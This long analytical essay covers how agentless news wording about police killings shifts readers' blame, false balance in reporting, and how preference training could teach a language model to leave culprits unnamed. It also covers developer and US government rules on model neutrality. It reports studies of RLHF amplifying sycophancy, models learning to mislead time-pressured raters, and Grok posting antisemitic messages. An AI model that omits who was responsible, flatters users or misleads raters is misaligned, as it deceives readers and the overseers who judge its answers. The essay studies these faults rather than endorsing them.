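Reporters often combine these structures. The study calls all four obfuscation, but that term is too harsh for the passive, since a passive sentence can still name the agent, as in one that ends "by a police officer."

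### What television viewers heard

The researchers matched closed captions of US television news from 2013 to 2019 to databases of killings. This gave them 192,944 stories about 5,759 people shot dead by police and 7,943 shot dead by civilians. They then used software to identify who did what to whom in each sentence about a death. They kept a story about a civilian killing only if the story named a suspect, because a reporter who doesn't know who the killer is can hardly avoid writing "a man was shot".

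At least one obscuring structure appeared in 35.6% of sentences about police killings and 28.8% of those about civilian killings. (These are shares of sentences in the paper's tables, though its introduction describes them as shares of stories.) The gap stayed at about 7 percentage points when the researchers compared coverage on the same station and controlled for the victim's age, sex and race. It widened to 12 points in the first sentence of a story, which viewers are most likely to take in.

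Part of the gap comes from passive sentences that name the officer. Among sentences that name no agent, the gap is 3.4 points overall and 7 points in first sentences. Television also left the killer out of about a quarter of the sentences on civilian killings, although all of those stories named a suspect somewhere. One sentence without an agent is therefore weak evidence that a whole story was evasive, since the sentence before it may have named the officer. The comparison between police and civilians is better evidence, because an earlier sentence may have named the killer in either kind of story.

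Newspapers mostly followed the same pattern. On television, the gap was also about twice as wide when the person police killed had no reported weapon (13 points) as when they had one (6 points).

### An experiment with one story

In March 2022 the researchers gave 2,402 American adults a short written story about a real police killing, without the names. In the story, an officer goes to a home after a report of domestic violence and shoots a 52-year-old man, who dies in hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions, and half of the participants also read that the man was reportedly armed. All participants then judged the officer and retold the story in their own words.

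The table shows the four headlines without their final words, "on Friday night". The bottom two rows give changes from the active version in percentage points.

| | Active | Passive | No agent, with nominalisation | Intransitive, with nominalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline** | "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" |
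| **Readers who held the officer morally responsible** | 72% | 2 lower (not significant) | 6 lower | 11 lower |
| **Retellings in which the officer shot or killed someone** | 92% | 1 lower (not significant) | 2 lower (not significant) | 16 lower |

The share of readers who held the officer morally responsible was 9 points lower for the two versions with no explicit agent than for the active version, a relative drop of 13%. Support for penalties also fell, by 7% for discipline within the department and 8% for legal penalties. The passive version that named the officer had no significant effect on any of these judgments.

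Nine points is a sizeable change. Telling readers that the man was reportedly armed also lowered the same share by 9 points, and most people would consider a weapon highly relevant to blame. However, mentioning the weapon reduced support for penalties nearly three times as much as the wording did.

The wording had only slight effects beyond the case itself. Participants could divide a possible $100 donation between a group that campaigns for police reform and one that looks after officers' safety and health. Those who read a version without an agent gave about $3 less to reform. They also gave lower estimates of how many people police kill each year, which happened to bring the average guess closer to the true figure of a little over 1,000.

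### Missing facts and calm style

None of the four versions uses loaded words or expresses feeling, so emotional tone can't explain the drop. The passive version is more detached than the active one but still states that the officer killed the man, and readers judged the officer about the same in both. Their judgments shifted when the text left out that the officer killed him. This suggests that a detached style does little harm in a chatbot's answer as long as the answer names who acted.

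Most readers worked out who fired even when the text did not say. About 90% of those who read that the man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" reported in their retelling that the officer had shot or killed someone, nearly as many as after the active version. Yet fewer of them held the officer morally responsible than readers of the active version did. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that the "officer-involved" wording changed how readers responded to the fact, perhaps because an active sentence creates a more vivid picture. Many readers missed the fact itself only when the story said that the man "died". About one in four readers of that version retold the story without saying that the officer shot anyone.

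The wording therefore affected blame in both cases, but it affected attribution mainly in the second. The story gives too little detail to settle whether the shooting was justified, so a lower share of readers blaming the officer is not in itself an error. A retelling that leaves out who fired is easier to fault.

The evidence that the passive is harmless is weaker than it appears in the table. The passive's estimated effect is a drop of 2 points, give or take about 6. When the story mentioned no weapon, the drop was 6 points and borderline statistically significant. Both versions without an agent also contained the police jargon "officer-involved shooting", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of leaving out the agent. The experiment also had no angry version, so it doesn't show the effect of heated wording.

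The wording also influenced how readers retold the story. After the active version, 73% of retellings used the active voice and 7% described the killing without an agent. After the intransitive version, the figures were about 38% and 29%. Participants wrote these accounts only minutes after reading, so the effect may not last. Still, a language model that summarises an agentless news report, or is trained on thousands of them, could also leave out the agent.

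### Where the wording comes from

In 2021 a Los Angeles police officer fired at a man in a shop, and a bullet went through a wall and killed 14-year-old Valentina Orellana-Peralta in a dressing room. The department tweeted that an officer-involved shooting had "occurred", that a round had "penetrated a wall", and that officers had then found a girl "who was struck by gunfire".

Moreno-Medina and colleagues suspect that statements like this one are a main source of television's wording. They first checked whether stations were catering to their viewers or following their owners' politics. Stations in Republican areas did not obscure responsibility more than those in Democratic areas, and conservative ownership made no visible difference.

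They then looked for official accounts of shootings on the websites of the 25 largest police departments. Six departments published them, and the researchers matched these accounts to television coverage of 60 killings. The more often an official account left out the agent, the more often television stories about the same killing did so too, and the link was strongest for stations in the department's own area. The researchers compared killings by the same department, so the result isn't only due to police and reporters both using vaguer language in some cities.

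This fits Tuchman's account of reporters who treat official statements as safe to print. But 60 killings is a small number, and the researchers do not call the evidence conclusive. After a confused shooting, police and reporters may both avoid saying who fired because neither knows yet.

The finding also makes the effects of preference training harder to test. If a model writes "officer-involved shooting", it may have picked up the phrase from news reports in its original training text, or from an article it has just looked up, rather than from raters' preference for calm wording. Only comparing the same model before and after preference training could separate these causes.

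The evidence for effects outside the experiment is much weaker. The researchers used a national survey that asks Americans whether their state should spend more or less on police. They selected about 23,000 respondents in areas where television had covered a police killing on the day of the interview or the day before. Support for police funding was higher where the coverage contained more obscuring structures. Coverage in the week after the interview had no such link with support, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

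But the survey did not record who had watched the news, and killings that reporters describe vaguely may differ in other ways from those they describe plainly. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Moreno-Medina and colleagues estimate that support rises 9.5% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of obscured sentences. At that rate, going from no obscured sentences to all obscured sentences would move the average answer by 3.4 points on a scale that runs only from one to five.

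### The napkin and the bill

*How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) is a precedent for the finding about "died". It tested how wording affects blame for accidents. In the first study, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs Smith who starts a fire in a restaurant as she gets up from dinner. In one version, "she flopped her napkin" onto a candle, toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "her napkin flopped" onto the candle, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions used the same nouns and verbs.

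Students who read the first version blamed Mrs Smith more than those who read the second (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

A follow-up study told readers how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. The wording still changed what they thought she should pay by $153. A third study used an event that nearly all of its 589 participants already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Readers assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame when they read that he "tore part of the bodice" and 30% when they read that "part of the bodice tore". Showing some of them a video of the moment, before or after they read about it, did not remove the effect.

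That last result suggests that a link to the evidence may not make up for a vague sentence. All three studies compared transitive with intransitive verbs, so they provide no evidence about the passive. They also concern accidents, where the intransitive can carry real information. A reader can sensibly take "the candle toppled" as a hint that Mrs Smith was unlucky rather than careless. The same hint is misleading in a report of an event that an official inquiry has traced to somebody's deliberate act.

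The effect has replicated in English but was weaker or undetectable in Croatian. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies with adults in the United States and students in Croatia. The American results closely matched the originals. In the first study, the gap in blame between the two versions was 0.58 standard deviations, against 0.53 in the original, and the gap in how much Mrs Smith should pay was 0.47, against 0.52. Among the Croatian students, the effect on blame was only 0.18, and the wording had no detectable effect on the payment in either study. A conference poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found effects on both blame and payment among American undergraduates.

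The napkin story may explain part of the difference. Tonković and colleagues suggest that Croatians may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for an accident, even one they consider the guest's fault. Posavec's University of Zagreb master's thesis, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (2023), therefore tested the effect of wording with 13 different accidents and 462 Croatian speakers. The wording changed blame in four of the accidents but didn't change the penalty in any of them.

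According to Posavec, Spanish and Japanese speakers use sentences like "the vase broke" for accidents more readily than English speakers do, so readers of those languages may have less reason to infer anything from the wording. A chatbot could therefore use equivalent sentences in different languages and leave its users with different ideas of who was at fault.

Wording and blame are also linked outside experiments, but the cause is harder to identify there. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913. When the charge was killing, 65% of cases with "killed" in the record ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 56% of cases with "died". Witnesses may have said "killed" more often when the defendant had clearly done it. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation with evidence that people who watched an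 event and thought it was intentional were more likely to describe it with transitive verbs.

### False balance and what readers think experts believe

An article can name the right culprit and still mislead readers by presenting the finding and a denial as equally well supported. Most research on this kind of false balance concerns climate change.

The best-known count is Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), which sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers ran between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution. Some of the early articles may have been fair when they appeared, since the UN's climate panel did not report a "discernible human influence" until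 1995, but that defence is weaker for articles from the end of the period.

Later studies found that false balance had become less common. Maxwell Boykoff reported in 2007 that US newspapers had moved towards the scientific consensus by about 2005. McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?*, examined nearly 5,000 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. They judged about 90% of the articles accurate on the human role in climate change, though several conservative papers did worse. The 53% figure, which still circulates, describes the newspapers of a generation ago. The later studies also suggest that a profession can abandon false balance while keeping its measured tone.

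These counts don't measure what readers concluded from the articles. Derek Koehler tested that kind of effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Although they had the full count in front of them, those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts. They were also worse at distinguishing issues on which nearly all the experts agreed from issues that divided them, and less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

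Imundo and Rapp's *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022) examines whether a writer can repair the damage. In three experiments, people who read arguments against the consensus on climate change came away thinking that experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared alongside, and whether or not the dissenting source was an expert. Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which emphasised the broad agreement among experts (Northwestern University, 2022). They did not come away thinking that experts agreed less, and in some cases they thought experts agreed more.

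This seems to conflict with Koehler's result, since his participants also had the information they needed and it didn't protect them. The most likely explanation is that a weight-of-evidence statement gives readers the conclusion they would have to draw themselves from a count. Timing may also have mattered, because Imundo and Rapp's participants read the statement after the competing arguments, when they were about to form a judgment. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, because the experiments in the two papers differed in many other ways.

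### From climate science to blame

Applying these results to blame is an inference. Imundo and Rapp asked about agreement among scientists on a general fact, whereas an attribution of blame usually rests on a particular investigation, such as the inquiry into the factory fire. A dissenting scientist can seem disinterested, but a factory owner accused of locking the exits has an obvious reason to deny it. Readers may discount that denial on their own, in which case false balance would do less harm. But they may trust a denial more if it comes from their own government or army.

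Still, Koehler's result gives some reason to think that an answer can contain all the relevant facts and leave readers with the wrong impression. Suppose a chatbot reports that the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17, and that Russia denies it. Both statements are true and the answer names the state responsible, but a reader might see the court's finding and Russia's denial as merely competing claims. The answer could add that international investigators traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade and that a Dutch court tested much of the evidence at trial. This would do for attribution roughly what Imundo and Rapp's statements did for climate science, and the answer would be just as calm.

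## How a reward for calm wording can penalise attribution

The participants in these experiments judged a police officer or a careless diner, whereas raters judge the answer itself. If raters dislike heated wording but don't object to naming a culprit, their choices can still produce a reward model that gives answers lower scores for naming one. The factory fire example, in which all figures are illustrative, shows how this happens.

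### From choices to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the chance that a rater picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1.10 gives 75%, and a lead of 2.20 gives 90%. To train a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

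Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to every answer's score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the resulting language model either, so this gap in the data is harmless, unlike the one in the fire example.

Suppose that an answer's reward depends on two features. T is 1 if the answer is calm and 0 if it is heated. A is 1 if it states that the owner locked the exits and 0 if it omits the owner. Then:

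reward = wT × T + wA × A

The reward model learns the weights wT and wA. A real reward model doesn't have labelled features like these, but its scores still depend on which properties of the winning answers it learns to reward.

### One kind of comparison, two weights

Suppose every pair in the data compares a calm answer that omits the owner with a heated answer that names the owner, and raters choose the calm one 75% of the time. The calm answer gets a reward of wT and the heated one gets wA. By the formula, wT − wA must be about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). The data determine only this difference between the weights.

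Many pairs of weights satisfy this. If calm tone has a weight of 1.10 and attribution has a weight of 0, calm wording earns reward and attribution makes no difference. If the weights are 0.55 and −0.55, half of the calm answer's lead comes from a penalty on attribution. If they are 2.10 and 1.00, attribution is rewarded too. All three pairs give the calm answer a 75% chance of winning, so more comparisons of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state the general rule in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that when two features are perfectly correlated, "disentangling their effects is not possible".

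Something other than the raters' choices therefore has to settle the weights. Developers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, to stop a model from fitting noise. That sum is 1.21 for the tone-only weights and 0.61 for the split weights. No fitting pair has a lower sum than the split, so the penalty selects it. *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026), an engineering paper, notes that a squared penalty tends to spread an effect among highly correlated features. Training that starts with both weights at zero reaches the same split even without a penalty, because each step raises wT by exactly as much as it lowers wA.

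When this reward model scores two calm answers, the one that doesn't name the owner scores 0.55 higher than the one that does, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the time. This happens even though no rater objected to attribution or saw two calm answers side by side.

The even split depends on the model detecting both features equally well, which is doubtful. Heated wording is obvious, but recognising that an answer omits the culprit requires knowing that there was one. If the signal for tone is three times as strong as the signal for attribution, the same penalty gives effective weights of about 0.99 for tone and −0.11 for attribution, and the model prefers the evasive answer in only 53% of pairs where both answers are calm. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supports this doubt, arguing that Bradley–Terry reward models are best at picking up surface features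 such as style, and may raise the weight on a "polite tone" even where politeness is irrelevant. The real penalty on attribution could well be much smaller than an even split would make it.

### How training enlarges a small penalty

The standard rule for the next stage multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/beta), then rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller beta allows the language model to move further from its starting behaviour.

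Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a calm answer that names the owner and one that doesn't. Under the split weights with beta at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the evasive answer by exp(0.55/0.5), or about 3, so the odds of attribution fall from 1:1 to about 1:3. With beta at 0.1, they would fall to about 1:240.

How often the model named the owner before training matters as much as beta. A model that already names the owner in 99% of its calm answers would still do so in 97% of them at a beta of 0.5. The mechanism should therefore reduce attribution most on questions where the model was initially about as likely to name the owner as not.

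Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this step and test it on a different fault, agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. A gap in reward therefore predicts which way behaviour moves, at least for sycophancy.

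A slight correlation in training data can have a large effect on behaviour. In one robotics task in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the data was slightly skewed towards states in which a robot arm was both doing well and moving fast. The learned reward was therefore slightly higher for faster movement, and optimising it made the arm spin very fast, into states that the reward had never been trained on.

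Shapira and colleagues' proof implies that even the tone-only weights can reduce attribution in the fire example, because the effect of training depends on whether reward and attribution go together in the starting model's answers. Suppose 40% of those answers are calm and evasive, 40% are heated and name the owner, 10% are calm and name the owner, and 10% are heated and evasive. Half of all answers then name the owner. Training on the tone-only weights, with beta at 0.5, makes about 90% of answers calm, and the share that name the owner falls to 26%. Checking only the calm answers would distinguish this effect from that of the split weights. Under the tone-only weights, 20% of calm answers name the owner both before and after training, whereas under the split weights that share falls.

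### Adding comparisons between calm answers

Collecting the missing comparisons corrects the reward model. Suppose raters also see pairs in which both answers are calm, and choose the one that names the owner 70% of the time. Both answers have the same tone, so these pairs determine wA directly, at about 0.85. The earlier comparisons still require wT to exceed wA by 1.10, so wT must be about 1.95. The model no longer penalises attribution, because the new comparisons show that these raters valued it all along but disliked heated wording more.

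The table shows the reward for each kind of answer under the three sets of weights. The percentages are each answer's share after training, if all four start at 25% and beta is 0.5. All figures are illustrative.

| Answer | Tone-only weights (1.10, 0) | Split weights (0.55, −0.55) | With calm pairs added (1.95, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm, names the owner** | 1.10 (45%) | 0 (19%) | 2.79 (83%) |
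| **Calm, omits the owner** | 1.10 (45%) | 0.55 (56%) | 1.95 (15%) |
| **Heated, names the owner** | 0 (5%) | −0.55 (6%) | 0.85 (2%) |
| **Heated, omits the owner** | 0 (5%) | 0 (19%) | 0 (under 1%) |

Under the split weights, the calm and accurate answer scores no higher than a heated one that leaves out the owner.

No real dataset is as lopsided as the first batch of fire comparisons, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call perfect correlation unrealistic. Their experiment suggests that strong correlation is also harmful. They took answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and built training sets in which the correlation between the two ranged from 0 to 0.9. A fixed formula that counted both qualities decided which answer in each pair was better. When they tested the reward models on pairs that broke the correlation, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%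 as the training correlation rose. On pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tests a reward model only on such pairs could easily miss the problem.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a way to check for this problem beforehand by measuring connectivity, or how well the pairs in a dataset cover the differences that a reward model will later have to judge. For a reward built from weighted features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. It is zero in the first batch of fire data, because a gain in calm always comes with a loss of attribution. Adding the calm pairs raises it above zero. In the paper's simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy,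 though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

A simpler check, common in ordinary regression, is whether any feature can be closely predicted from the others. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to 12,249 human choices between scientific answers to estimate how much the number and variety of citations affected each choice. Before interpreting the weights, they confirmed that their features passed this check. Estimating separate weights for tone and attribution requires the same check, and the first batch of fire data would fail it completely.

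The easiest way to make a calm pair is to remove any mention of the owner from a good answer, but Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit pairs well when one answer is an edited copy of the other. Adding pairs to correct a fault can also go too far. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs that penalised a single fault, disagreement with human raters fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness but rose by 4 or 5 points for flattery and list formatting.

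### Three other routes to evasion

A model could also learn to leave out who was responsible even without a confound between tone and attribution. There are three plausible reasons for this, and they need different remedies.

Raters may be unable to check the facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online raters to judge whether sentences from a Google chatbot were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preference training made raters under time pressure approve of more answers while barely improving the answers' correctness. A rater who can't tell a true attribution from a false one has no reason to reward the true one. That alone would make the rater indifferent between a calm answer that names who was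 responsible and one that doesn't, so it leaves attribution unprotected more than it penalises it. The remedy is to give raters the inquiry's findings. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters search results and quoted evidence made them more accurate on the cases where an AI checker was unsure, while showing them the checker's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much.

Raters may instead fear a false accusation more than an omission. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that the owner locked the exits, and considers a false accusation nine times as bad as leaving out a true one. Naming the owner then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 for omission, so the rater will prefer omission unless they are more than 90% sure. This policy is reasonable and close to warranted restraint. It becomes a problem if the reward model learns to prefer omission whether or not there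 is doubt, and then applies that preference to events that an inquiry has settled.

Finally, the scoring rule itself may reward blurred attribution. An AI judge can place each answer between two opposed sides and give the midpoint the highest reward, as the judge for political framing does in Phan, Kim and colleagues' *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). If the sides disagree about who acted, an answer at the midpoint will blur the attribution. Adding calm pairs would not help, because the same judge would score them by the same rule. A rule that rewarded the midpoint only in wording would not affect attribution.

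| Route | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone and attribution confounded in the data** | Raters shown two calm answers do not favour the evasive one, but a reward model trained on ordinary pairs does. Adding calm pairs removes the penalty. | Raters favour evasion in calm pairs themselves, or the reward model's penalty survives the addition of calm pairs. |
| **Raters who cannot check facts** | Raters choose a false attribution about as often as a true one. Giving them the inquiry's findings makes them choose the true one more. | Raters tell true from false without help, or the findings do not change their choices. |
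| **Raters who fear a false accusation** | Raters omit the owner more often as the charge gets graver or the evidence weaker. They accept an equally uncertain cause that accuses nobody, such as lightning. | Raters avoid naming lightning as often as they avoid naming the owner, or still prefer omission when they are certain what the owner did. |
| **A rule that rewards the midpoint** | Evasion appears where an event has two recognised sides, even if the judge has the evidence, and a stronger denial by one side shifts the answer. | Evasion is just as common for events that nobody disputes, or persists when developers train without the rule. |

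More than one route may operate at once, and a single overall preference will not separate them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when answers have both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge by whichever feature stands out, and it recommends asking for a separate rating of each feature. If raters who score attribution separately still mark it down in calm answers, the confound cannot be the whole explanation. If they favour attribution but the reward model penalises it, the confound becomes the most likely explanation.

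## What developers and governments ask of models

If the scoring rule can teach evasion, it matters what developers tell their models and AI judges to aim for. Developers rarely publish full scoring instructions, but some publish the principles behind them. These principles are evidence of what a developer intends to reward, but they do not show what a model learned. Askell and colleagues write that Claude may not always live up to Anthropic's constitution, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

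### Anthropic's character traits

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) provides the most direct published evidence of a reward for balance. The post gives seven examples of character traits that the company has trained its models on since early 2024. Each trait is a short first-person statement, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to it. One trait is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues the model believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement.

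The trait about being unidentifiable depends on how an answer looks to a reader, and readers associate many facts with one political side. An American who reads that Joe Biden won the 2020 election fairly may place the writer on the left, however neutral the wording. A judge that scored answers on this trait alone might therefore favour a vaguer answer. It might even mark a plain sentence about a factory owner who locked the exits as sympathetic to trade unions. The trait about partisan stances carries less of this risk, because reasonable people no longer disagree about who locked the exits once the inquiry has reported.

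Anthropic also lists the behaviour it wants from Claude on political topics. Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on any subject, and should use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible. A sentence such as "The owner locked two exits" meets both requirements. But the company describes putting this list into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, and calls that method "not foolproof". None of the seven published training traits mentions accuracy, though one commits Claude to "objective data". The seven are only a sample, and Anthropic does not disclose how much each counted, so they don't show that training ignored accuracy.

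The duty to present several perspectives applies only where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The "or" makes this hard to apply to the fire, because "who is to blame?" is both a factual and a moral question. A model could treat the moral disagreement as a reason to give several perspectives on the whole question, including the facts about the locked exits. The duty is better read as covering only the moral part, since the duty of accuracy has no exception for morally disputed subjects, but Anthropic's list does not make this explicit.

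### What Claude's constitution adds

The constitution is more explicit. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people with deeply opposed views. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and should not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. This restraint is meant mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It does not excuse false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it.

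That instruction would settle the factual part of the fire case. The constitution also counts it as deception when Claude deliberately creates a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. The calm answer that mentions two locked exits and leaves out the owner contains only true statements, so it breaks this rule only if the model meant to mislead. A model that picked up the habit from a skewed reward may have had no such intention. The constitution also asks Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness, but a habit learned this way may not be deliberate either.

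Anthropic aims to keep all its other training and guidance consistent with its constitution, so on paper the duty to state clear evidence outranks any wish to seem to have no political leaning. The company gives models reasons as well as rules because it wants them to apply broad principles in new situations, which leaves them to decide when the evidence is clear.

### OpenAI's rules on omission and false neutrality

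OpenAI comes closer to prohibiting evasion outright. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids a model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. A separate rule against lying also forbids it to deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", unless someone with authority over the model explicitly instructs otherwise. The identity of the person who locked the exits is clearly information of this kind.

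On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the best-supported position. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, and the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. This exception does not help a model decide whether a particular campaign of killing was a genocide, which is what Wales and Wikipedia's editors were arguing about.

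When there are several significant views, OpenAI wants the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Wikipedia bases weight on reliable sources alone. OpenAI's two measures can conflict, since most people in a country may accept their government's denial even when almost no evidence supports it.

The Spec also warns against "false neutrality" in cases with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Its examples are easy. In one, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the wrong answer begins by calling this a complex question with many perspectives. Few people would ask this, and very few would disagree about the answer. The fire is a harder case because it mixes settled facts with a moral dispute.

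In one of two more useful historical examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer supplies it, but first states that "his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions" and names forced collectivisation, political purges and the gulag as causes. It attributes blame calmly and directly, even though the user asked for one side.

The other example concerns Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects a refusal to discuss it, and also rejects a pleasant answer about the square's monuments and public gatherings that never mentions 1989, noting that it "evades the point of the question". The approved answer calls the events a massacre. But its printed text omits the middle of the story, which would presumably include who killed the protesters, and then describes discussion of the protests in China as "heavily censored" without naming the government as the censor.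 Most readers will infer who was responsible. Still, a judge that used the example as a guide would learn that an answer must mention the massacre, but much less about whether it must name those responsible.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI's reorganised Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, which only an explicit request can override, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to people's preferences. A user who writes angrily about the fire might get a warmer reply than one who writes coolly, but both should get the same account of the locked exits.

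Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. The criticism also applies to the older example about tall people. A model would learn more about attribution from an example in which an accused party denies a well-supported finding.

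A company that builds a product on the model can change much of this. The October 2025 edition gives developers broad latitude, and one of its examples lets a developer instruct a chatbot to deflect when a user asks which model it runs on. A factory owner's firm could try a similar instruction for questions about the fire. OpenAI notes that using its models to mislead others may break its usage policies, which its enforcement staff would handle. The rule is stricter in ChatGPT itself, where the model must not let outside customisation introduce omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Anthropic likewise lets customers who use Claude through its API set aside its political standards, subject to its usage policy.

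xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. For a few days in July 2025 they told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On its face this is a rule in favour of unwelcome facts. xAI removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages, although the company later blamed other instructions for them. The condition about substantiation did not prevent the messages, which is a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from a sensible sentence in its instructions.

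### The US rules for federal purchases

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, and in it Trump expresses reluctance to regulate models on the private market. But developers often sell versions of the same model to agencies and private customers, so the order may affect other users too. Anthropic dates its traits to early 2024, so the order cannot explain their origin.

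The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

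The order defines neutrality by what it forbids, and it does not tell a model to take a middle position between two sides. Together, the principles favour naming the factory owner, since an accurate statement about who locked an exit is not an ideological dogma. The risk is in enforcement, because the order's only example of dogma is associated with one side of American politics. A vendor therefore has more reason to worry about some accurate statements than about others.

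The White House budget office kept both definitions in the guidance it issued to agencies on December 11, 2025. It told agencies to make compliance a material term of their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. That month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a standard clause containing the same principles.

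Neither the order nor the guidance gives a method for deciding whether a disputed answer is neutral. Documents about a model can describe the developer's policy on political topics, but an agency would have to read the model's answers to find out whether they leave out who was to blame.

### The fire and MH17 under each set of rules

The table shows how three texts apply to the factory fire after the inquiry, and to flight MH17 after the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible and Russia rejected the ruling. The OpenAI entries are based on the October 2025 wording.

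| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | US purchasing principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who locked the exits?** | The owner. The evidence is clear, so Claude should say so. | The owner. Deliberately leaving this out would count as lying by omission. | The owner. Factual answers must be truthful. |
| **Was the owner morally at fault?** | Claude should set out the main views if informed people disagree, and need not give its own. | The model should give context without a stance, unless it treats the case as a fundamental human rights violation. | There is no direct rule, beyond the ban on built-in partisan or ideological judgments. |
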